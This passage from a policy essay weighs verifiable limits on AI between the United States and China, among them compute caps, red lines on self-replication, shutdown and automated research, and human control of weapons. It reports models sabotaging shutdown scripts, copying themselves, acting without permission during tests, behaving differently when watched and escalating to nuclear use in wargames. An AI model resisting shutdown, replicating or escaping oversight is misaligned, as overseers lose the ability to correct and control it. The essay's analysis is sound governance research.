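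The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The factor of 3 comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 examined language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The factor of 60 comes from an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 that included later stages. It tracked the least compute any model had needed so far to reach each level of performance on a set of tests. The factor of 60 is a weighted average of the results, and their median is 16.

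All of these estimates rely on thin data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon master the tests that researchers use to compare them. Epoch AI notes that fitting lines to so few models has occasionally produced rates as high as 30,000 a year. Researchers also tend to assume that all developers have equally good methods, which is clearly false and could make one estimate up to nine times too high. Epoch AI guesses 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That range is too wide for negotiators to predict how quickly a cap would lose its effect.

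A cap might itself slow this progress. Some improvements, such as the Transformer, help more in larger training runs, so developers kept below 10²⁴ operations would benefit less from them. Epoch AI discusses experiments that imply that better algorithms make training only 2.23 times as efficient each year at a scale of 10²³ operations. At that rate, a training run at a fixed cap could achieve after two years what had previously required five times as much compute. But the experiments were far smaller than real training runs and left out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress.

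The higher estimates also describe how quickly developers catch up with existing models. Once someone has trained a strong model, others can train a smaller one to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. But developers have nothing to imitate when they pursue an ability that no model has yet. The high estimates are therefore a better guide to how soon small runs could reproduce today's best models than to how soon they could surpass them.

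This is somewhat reassuring for a treaty meant to stop new dangers. However, negotiators would have to decide whether the compute used to produce the original model counts toward the total for a model that imitates it. If it did not, a developer could use an existing model to get around much of the cap.

### Getting more from a model after training

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they use more computation per answer. This inference scaling can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much computation per answer can improve performance by the same amount as doing 3 to 10 times as much pre-training.

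If that range is applied four times, 10,000 times as much inference would be worth between about 80 and 10,000 times as much pre-training. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train might then perform like one that took between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁸. In Ord's own example, the equivalent is 10²⁷. Current techniques often plateau before a 10,000-fold increase in inference, although OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much inference compute as the company's smallest earlier reasoning model.

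The extra computation needed limits how widely anyone can do this. If each copy of a model needs 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of inference might require large sites that inspectors already watch. But someone who needs only a few very good answers, for example to design a weapon, would not have to run many copies.

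Post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from text, often by rewarding it for good answers, creates a similar problem. The MIRI draft sets a limit of 10²³ on modifying existing models because anyone can download some of the strongest ones. A treaty would also have to specify whether the compute used for several smaller modifications is added together, as it is under California's law. The evidence on how much post-training can achieve is mixed. Ord thinks Grok 4 gained little from the enormous amount xAI spent on post-training.

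Ord suggests that regulators could add a second, lower threshold for models that use a lot of inference, but warns that this would "blur the clear demarcation lines" that make the current rules work. Regulators could also test what a model can do with a large inference budget, but that would bring back the difficulty of measuring ability. Ord still thinks compute thresholds are worth keeping, since the most capable models will probably continue to need a lot of training.

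Developers may also learn to spread a large training run across many small sites, which would weaken any limit that depends on finding large sites.

### Could governments stop better methods?

Finke observes that a compute cap alone would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the amount developers commonly use. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose systems, new kinds of AI and more efficient chips. A technical body would decide which projects to ban and which only to monitor. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

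Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the work depends on a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and protect those who report violations. If many of them moved to a secret project, a rival might notice.

But a project on training methods may need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which makes it easier to hide than a large training run. The Soviet biological weapons program employed far more people and stayed hidden for years. A state that secretly found a better method could also use it in a training run below the cap, and inspectors who counted the operations correctly would find no breach. Barnett adds that AI systems able to do the research themselves would make tracking human researchers much less useful.

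### Who would change the number?

If research restrictions failed, governments would have to lower the cap to keep it effective. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues see this need for consensus as protection against pressure to weaken the treaty. But an unchanged cap also weakens the treaty when training methods improve, so either government could loosen the limit by refusing to lower it.

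The two governments would often have reason to disagree about revisions to the limit. The one with better methods could do more with the permitted compute, so it would lose more from a cut. It would also have reason to hide how much its methods had improved, while its rival would have reason to exaggerate the improvement. Each revision could start the kind of quarrel over relative advantage that ended the naval treaties.

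They could avoid repeated negotiations by agreeing in advance to cut the cap by a fixed factor every year, using a simple rule such as "one-tenth of last year's limit". But if they chose a factor of 3 and methods improved by a factor of 10, the cap would allow 11 times as much effective compute after two years. A schedule that was too strict would put steadily more pressure on governments to abandon it. Even an accurate schedule would eventually make the cap too low for inspectors to enforce reliably. After four years of tenfold cuts, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would be 10²⁰, which 16 H100s can reach in less than five hours.

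Governments would also need a way to raise the cap if AI became safer to develop. Finke compares several conditions for doing so. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedents, but the danger may not have passed by then. Companies that expected the limit to expire could also prepare for a burst of development once it did. Expert agreement that the risks had fallen might track the danger better, but governments could reject the experts' judgment or disagree with each other about what it was.

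Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organization set up at the start would specify conditions for safe development. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center. The MIRI draft would require a year's notice and make a departing state give up its large groups of chips.

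Finke tentatively ranks how well a condition reflects the real risk above whether everyone can verify it. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. For a limit without an outside enforcer, I would rank verifiability higher.

If one government decided that the condition had been met and the other did not, the first would begin a larger training run and the second would consider it a breach.

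### Would a ban on training be easier to keep?

A compute cap still has advantages over most graded limits. The parties can count operations, the largest runs need sites that are hard to hide, and several governments already use round numbers such as 10²⁶ as thresholds. Small violations would also matter little at first. If the best models take 10²⁶ operations, a state that secretly exceeded the cap by using 1.5 × 10²⁴ would gain almost nothing, much like a nuclear power with a few extra warheads under New START. But as methods improve, the gap between the cap and the compute needed for a powerful model shrinks.

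Choosing a round number also helps only partly. Negotiators are unlikely to haggle over 1.7 × 10²⁴, but 10²³ and 10²⁵ are as round as 10²⁴. If a government gave up a cap at one power of ten, the next obvious place to stop would be ten times higher.

In a rule such as "no new large training runs", the word "large" has the same weakness as "some gas". A stricter rule would forbid all training at large data centers and allow them only to run existing models. Training changes a model's parameters and running it does not, so this rule rests on something closer to a difference in kind.

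It may also be easier to check. With current methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to run one. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers but not the data needed to train efficiently across many groups. Inspectors could then check the connections instead of accounting for nearly every hour of the chips' time.

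Better training methods would erode such a ban more slowly, because large sites would not be allowed any training runs that those methods could improve. The remaining danger would come from small, hidden groups of chips. Sixteen H100s could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, and better methods would produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Governments would argue mainly about activity too small to detect, as they now do about nuclear tests.

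But the ban would stop companies from using their large data centers to update their models or to train new systems for medicine and driving. If governments made exceptions for these uses, inspectors would again have to judge which training was allowed. The distinction between training and running models could also blur, as Barnett warns, since it depends on how developers build AI today. Developers already run models to produce data for further training, so part of a forbidden training run could look like ordinary use.

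A ban on training would also preserve the American lead, which Finke puts at about seven months, and China might refuse it for that reason. The MIRI cap has the same drawback, because it lets both countries keep the models they have. Neither rule would stop those models from becoming more useful through inference scaling or from helping researchers find better ways to train their successors.

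## Can limits on AI autonomy and self-improvement serve as lines?

Inspectors can count training compute, but it is only a proxy for what people fear. Some scientists would rather prohibit the dangers directly, such as an AI system that copies itself, builds its own successor or escapes human control. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a group of Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing and proposed five such prohibitions. The first, in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would ban any system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. It covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability. The other four concern seeking power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out damaging cyberattacks and deceiving regulators about any of these.

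A larger campaign began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has also signed. The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none, which probably made signatures easier to collect.

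The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a workshop that brought 76 experts from 16 countries to London in December 2025. It was one of six workshops, held in five countries, that the organizers say each arrived at the same six areas of concern, including loss of control. The organizers see this as potential convergence, but people can agree that loss of control matters without agreeing on which act would cross a line. Some of the London participants wanted to ban models that update themselves while in use. Others wanted to keep advanced models away from large financial and cloud-computing services. None of the lines proposed in the report had the participants' full agreement.

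### What have governments done?

In September 2026, UN human rights chief Volker Türk called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). That month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Participants at the November summit in Barbados urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, Xinhua reported.

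The American government has been much less receptive. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly his country would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He objected to a worldwide scheme, and his government agreed to a dialogue with China that month, so this does not rule out a limit between the two countries. But by early December governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted, and Guterres was asking for a framework within another year.

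### Copying without permission

A ban on self-replication looks like the easiest of these lines to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts it with a ban on seeking power. An AI system that asks for more computing power may be seeking power or just carrying out its task, whereas copying itself is an identifiable action with an identifiable result.

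But data centers start and stop copies of models all day as demand changes, and AI agents often launch other agents to help with a task. A copy would break the rule only if nobody had approved it, so governments would have to decide whether a company could approve all of a system's copies in advance. The Beijing statement also forbids systems that are *able* to copy themselves without approval, even if they never do. A model could gain that ability during training, and so cross the line, without anyone noticing.

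An experiment from December 2024 shows how the two readings can lead to different verdicts. Researchers at Fudan University gave two openly available models control of a computer that held the models' files and told them to replicate. Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a working copy of itself in half of the trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in 90 percent. The researchers concluded that AI had already crossed the self-replication red line. A skeptic could reply that people had asked for the copies and given the models access to the files.

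To escape, a model would also have to get out of a guarded network and find other computers to run on. GPT-6 Astra's capture of the Zero Energy network suggests that models now have some of the necessary skills. Models also sometimes act without permission. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts from July 2026 of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. AISI alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. None of this shows a model copying itself out of its developer's control and staying out, but it would be hard to assure a rival that current models could not do so.

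The developer would see a model's escape first, in its own logs. A rival might learn of it only when the escaped copy caused trouble on other people's computers, and would then have to work out whose model it was. The developer might also want to hide the accident, as the Soviet government hid the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk.

On the other hand, a government would gain little by breaking this rule on purpose, because it could approve a million copies of a model if it wanted them. States should therefore find the ban easy to keep, but it would not restrain a government willing to approve dangerous systems. The most likely breach is an accident, and retaliation does little to deter accidents. A channel for reporting AI incidents, like the one the United States and China agreed to in September, may be more useful than a threat of retaliation.

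### An off switch

The Global Call's example of a shutdown rule would forbid developing AI systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". Two governments could show each other that they were following such a rule. Inspectors might choose a running system at random, as they chose missiles under New START, and watch the operators stop it. They would not need to see how the model worked.

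A successful demonstration would not prove that the system would stop in a crisis, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. An engineer could still have cut the power, so a treaty would have to specify whether attempting to prevent a shutdown counts as a breach when people can still stop the system.

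Nobody can switch off every copy of a model that anyone can download, so a strict shutdown rule would prohibit the release of such models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Chinese companies have released many of the strongest downloadable models, so China might see the rule as aimed at its industry. A looser rule could require only that operators be able to stop the copies they run. Nearly all current systems would probably pass, but an operator could not stop other copies of a dangerous model running elsewhere.

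Even so, each government has its own reason to want an off switch. A state that can't stop its own AI is in danger whatever its rival does, so this rule fits Sheehan's idea of "AI safety in parallel". Governments would be tempted to break the rule later, if they let AI run power grids or air defenses. They might keep the switch but be unable to use it, because turning off the AI would do as much damage as leaving it on.

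### Where does AI-run research begin?

The third candidate is a ban on AI systems that do AI research without people. This ban could matter most, since a system that designs a better successor could start a cycle in which each generation builds the next one faster. It is also the hardest line to draw, because AI companies already use AI for much of this work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

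Amodei calls self-improvement "a broad spectrum of activities" in a later essay, quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and objects that people treat it as a yes-or-no matter. At one end of the spectrum, AI writes code for filtering data or makes chips do arithmetic more efficiently, as it has for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei says AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future.

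AI development has already moved through much of the self-improvement spectrum. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it has reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Participants in the London workshop objected that any threshold would look arbitrary because self-improvement had already begun.

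A simple calculation shows why a ban on fully automated research would still allow so much partial automation. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do theirs at their usual speed.

| Share of the original work that people still do | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 10 percent | 10 times |
| 1 percent | 100 times |
| None | No limit from human work |

If the ban applied only when humans did none of the work, a hundredfold speedup would be legal, though real research would speed up less because experiments also have to wait for chips. Such a ban would be an easy target for salami tactics, because a company could approach the line by removing one human task at a time, and no single removal would look like the moment when AI took over.

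The Beijing statement's requirement of human approval and assistance is less categorical than it sounds, because a person can approve a long list of AI-designed experiments without reading it, and can assist just by restarting a crashed computer. The London participants expected governments and companies to claim that superficial oversight was enough, on the grounds that they had to win the race against China.

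Outsiders would have trouble seeing any of this. An inspector might find a large training run at a data center but could not tell from its electricity use whether a person or a model had designed it. A company may also keep its best research model to itself, which would limit what a rival might learn from using the models it sells.

### What do AI researchers think of red lines?

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) put these questions to AI researchers in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The others came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry.

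Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen worried that it would amplify other dangers by speeding everything up. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

They were split on whether red lines would help, and even supporters saw serious difficulties. A forecaster at a nonprofit described the main one: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A red line such as "no autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. Using a score on a particular test instead would make measurement easy, but a harmless model could reach that score and a dangerous one could fall short of it.

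One professor suggested the ability to write 10,000 lines of correct code as a milestone, and two governments could test for that. But 15 of the researchers distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and most expected ideas to be harder for AI. A model might write flawless code and still be unable to tell which experiment was worth running. A ban at 10,000 lines would then restrict useful programming tools long before AI could do research alone.

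Others worried about timing and compliance. One researcher at a leading company thought any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass it without much happening. Another, who had left such a company, said that drawing lines too early would hold back useful work, but that they would be useless if drawn too late. A third researcher, also at a company, expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare".

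One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Schelling made a similar case for "no gas". The objection about concreteness is therefore weaker against a limit between rival states than against domestic regulation. But a crude rule still has to forbid something that matters, or neither side will lose much when the other breaks it.

Field and colleagues report that almost all the researchers favored more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. Reports would not restrain anyone directly, but they could give rivals some of the shared information that a later limit would depend on.

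The sample was small and not random, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the counts are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. The interviews also took place over a year ago, before many of the advances that have made the question pressing. They provide little evidence about China. One professor in China said that people there found runaway self-improvement implausible and that companies cared more about making money from applications. If Chinese officials share that view, they may see little reason to accept burdensome restrictions, though they might also not mind giving up something they consider implausible.

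### Anthropic's two-week wait

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a rule that does not require defining when AI research becomes automated. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. Amodei called this an experiment and said the waiting period might grow longer. He also proposed a legal waiting period for the whole industry, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

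The 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, they lose a little over two days of progress. If it would double the speed, they lose seven days. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model is a big step forward, which is also when people most need time to study it.

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that keeping a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid automation would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a 60-to-90-day wait, he estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer delays assume that the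 rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

By comparison, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to delay its next large training run by at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. If that is right, a rule about how developers use models could slow progress more than a short pause in training.

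A rival government could not easily tell whether Anthropic was keeping the rule. It would have to know when training ended and what employees did with the model over the next two weeks. It would also have to agree that the model had advanced the frontier. Evaluators inside the company could check some of this, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's. But the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by an American company, and American officials would have similar doubts about a Chinese company's evaluators.

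A Chinese developer could adopt the same wait without a treaty, and two weeks is a small part of the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But neither side could be sure that the other was waiting. Anthropic also chose a much shorter wait than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, which suggests that a company will make only a small sacrifice unless it knows that its competitors are making one too.

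A waiting period may be easier to apply than a limit on the degree of automation, even though the number of days is also a graded limit. Two governments with access to the same records could agree on whether anyone had used a model for research before day 15. They would find it much harder to agree on whether people had done 5 percent or 10 percent of the research.

### Rules for models or rules for people?

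The essay on the OECD site separates unacceptable uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, from unacceptable behavior by AI systems. Governments have mostly regulated uses. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

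An advantage of limits on use is that outsiders may see a violation and be able to trace it to a government. As Schwab and colleagues point out, however, enforcement has to wait for harm. That may be acceptable when someone uses AI to impersonate a politician, since a court can act afterward. But if a system has escaped human control, a later response may not restore that control.

A limit on what a model can do would apply earlier, but someone has to show that the model is within it. The OECD essay considers whether developers can prove that their systems will not cross a given red line and concludes that "probably they cannot". Developers do not understand well enough how the models work, and users keep finding prompts that get around safeguards. The United States at least knew that it had closed its germ weapons program, even if it could not prove this to the Soviet Union. A government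 that promised to keep AI within a limit might not know whether it was keeping that promise.

The essay suggests defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then studying the cases in between until little uncertainty remains. This could work for rivals if few real systems fell in the gray area. But automated research is moving through that area now, and in Hoffman and colleagues' model, even a little private uncertainty can make a threshold break down.

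Governments could instead regulate what developers do before any harm occurs. For example, they could require developers to get a named person's signed approval before letting a model start a large training run, rather than forbid models that can improve themselves. Inspectors who already monitored the data centers could match each run to a signature. A run without one would be a clear breach, even if the two governments disagreed about how capable the model was. But inspectors could not tell from a signature whether the person understood what the AI had designed.

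## Can human control over weapons serve as a line?

The clearest limit on AI that the United States and China have both put in writing covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. When President Biden and President Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese account, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints beside the American one, contains the same phrase. Only the American account adds that both leaders want to develop military AI prudently.

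The United States gave up nothing by making the statement, because a national security memo had already ruled out using AI to get around launch procedures a month earlier. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reports that China had resisted a public declaration before the statement. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, and he presented the principle as a place to start.

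Two years later the wording was looser. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving three versions of the rule, covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, "major military actions", or only the launch of a "major military operation". The first would forbid a ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles, while the third would let thousands of drones choose their own targets once a general had ordered the offensive.

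No written statement from the talks included any of these versions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI that always remains under human control but does not mention weapons. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. If one government accused the other of a breach, each could choose the version that suited it.

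### Why would a state keep the nuclear decision human?

Few leaders want to give up the most important decision they could ever make. They also have little to gain from making it faster, because a country whose missile submarines would survive a surprise attack can wait to find out what happened before it retaliates.

Waiting can be valuable. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if an attack killed them. They rejected it and instead built Perimeter, which left the final step to a small crew in a bunker.

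A state is most tempted to automate its nuclear response when it fears losing its leaders and most of its weapons in the first minutes of a war. In 2019 two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond and that the United States should consider an automated system of its own. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and might feel this pressure more strongly. Human control is therefore easy to maintain only while both sides trust their forces to survive a first strike.

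If China let software decide on a launch, the United States would gain nothing by copying it. Each state keeps the decision human mainly for its own safety, as in Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", so the rule hardly needs a threat to enforce it. That helps, because neither side can check whether the other complies. No government will show a rival how its nuclear command works, and a missile looks the same whether a president or a program ordered the launch. A state that wanted an automatic system to deter attacks would have to reveal it, which might expose some breaches. But the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret. One of the system's designers later said it was meant partly to reassure Soviet leaders that they did not have to launch at the first warning.

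AI can also influence a nuclear decision without making it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that the United States and China are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years. An officer with time to check other evidence might catch 95 percent of these, so one would reach the country's leader every 200 years on average. If the officer has two minutes and sees only the software's conclusion, they might catch only 50 percent, and a false alarm would reach the leader every 20 years on average. Both arrangements comply with the Lima statement because a human still makes the decision.

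### Who wants a ban on killer robots?

A wider rule would forbid machines from deciding to kill anyone with any weapon. Governments have discussed this since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In a November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve such control.

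In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) explain that meaningful control requires more than having a person formally "in the loop". The person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in if something goes wrong and answer for the result. Each of these is a matter of degree. An operator may have a rough understanding of a drone's software, watch six drones at once and have four seconds to stop an attack. Two governments could both promise meaningful control and disagree about whether this operator had it.

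Pentagon policy instead requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not ban autonomous weapons. China says it supports a ban, but Breaking Defense reports that China counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. This definition makes the line very clear by putting it where it restrains almost nobody, since hardly any army would want such a weapon.

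In November 2023 a UN committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States voted in favor, Russia voted against and China abstained. The resolution called for attention to the problem, which is much easier to support than a prohibition.

The convention's members met in Geneva for five days in November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Most wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue until 2028. Some governments objected even to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument. Conference president Julien Thoni said the next stage should be to work out which weapons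 international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows with restrictions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

### How much does the person still decide?

Existing weapons already leave people with very different amounts of control.

| What a person does | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approves or rejects targets | Suggests them | Systems that help intelligence officers choose targets |
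| Picks a target and sends the drone | Steers the last part of the flight | Many Ukrainian attack drones |
| Watches and can interrupt | Detects, selects and fires | The Phalanx gun on American warships |
| Chooses an area and a type of target in advance | Searches, selects and attacks | Israel's Harpy, which hunts radar transmitters |

The Harpy dates from the 1990s, when China bought some. Anyone who wants to ban machine decisions to kill therefore has to explain why the ban would not cover a weapon that destroys a radar and perhaps kills its crew.

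In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies toward autonomy. A jammer can cut the radio link between pilot and drone just before the drone hits. With terminal guidance, the pilot locks on to a target and the software finishes the attack without the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy could raise the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints, an army would need about 130 drones to hit 100 targets instead of about 670.

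The pilot of such a drone still chooses what to attack, so the army gets this advantage without giving up the human decision. But the same jamming also gives the army a reason to send drones into an area before anyone has seen a target and let the software find one. These drones might have the same camera and computer as the piloted ones and differ only in their software. Even an enemy that captured one might not be able to tell whether a person or the software had been choosing the targets.

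A UN panel has already encountered this problem in Libya. In 2021 it reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could attack without a link to its operator. The panel did not establish whether any drone had selected and killed someone on its own.

American air strikes on Iran in 2026 raise a different difficulty, because they complied with every version of Bessent's rule if American officers approved each target. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that the United States used AI to select targets and that this let it hit an unprecedented number in a short time. Other reports described civilian casualties. AsiaOne reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, cited AI-directed strikes in that war as evidence that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

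Approval can become a formality as the number of targets grows. Suppose ten officers each spend 12 hours a day reviewing targets suggested by software. With 100 targets a day, they have 72 minutes for each one. With 1,000, they have about seven minutes, and with 10,000 they have 43 seconds. No single number marks the point where the officers stop deciding. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a software-suggested target in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

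A government may also resist writing down a limit that it mostly observes. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed publicly with Anthropic over restrictions the company wanted on military uses of its models, including use in fully autonomous weapons.

### Does the public see full autonomy as different?

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each group, the AI either advised people, acted with a person in the loop or acted alone.

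Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries. This ranking alone does not show that people see it as a separate category, since it would also come last if they simply disliked each increase in lethality or automation.

Better evidence comes from people who reject machine decisions about life and death on principle. Their objection mattered most for fully autonomous lethal force and only to a limited extent for other uses. For military AI in general, the best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was beneficial, followed by how willing they were to use military force. Most people therefore do not seem to object to military AI as such, but some treat a machine that kills by itself as different in kind.

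Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that some people see dangerous AI as something their own country needs. If so, campaigns that stress how powerful autonomous weapons are could weaken support for a ban.

Opinion also depends on what people think the weapons will do. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and two colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. If many people object because the weapons make mistakes, their opposition may fade as the weapons improve.

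Support was highest in China. A Chinese leader might therefore face less political backlash at home for crossing this line than an American one, although the Chinese public also has less influence over its government. An older Ipsos poll in 28 countries found that 61 percent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported them. That is a clear majority, but smaller than the near-unanimous opposition one would expect from a taboo.

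### Would a language model hold back?

No one has used nuclear weapons in war for eight decades, and scholars still dispute why. A model trained on human writing might have learned the same restraint. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested this in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) with 21 simulated crises. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers and chose actions on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

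At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model made a concession or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Full strategic attacks were rare. To the extent that the models had a stopping place, it was between small and large nuclear weapons. The people who wanted a firebreak in the 1950s thought no stopping place existed there.

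The set-up greatly affected the results. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, as one would expect from the theory of repeated games. A game that stops after the last turn leaves out most of the aftermath of a nuclear strike, which real leaders would have to live with.

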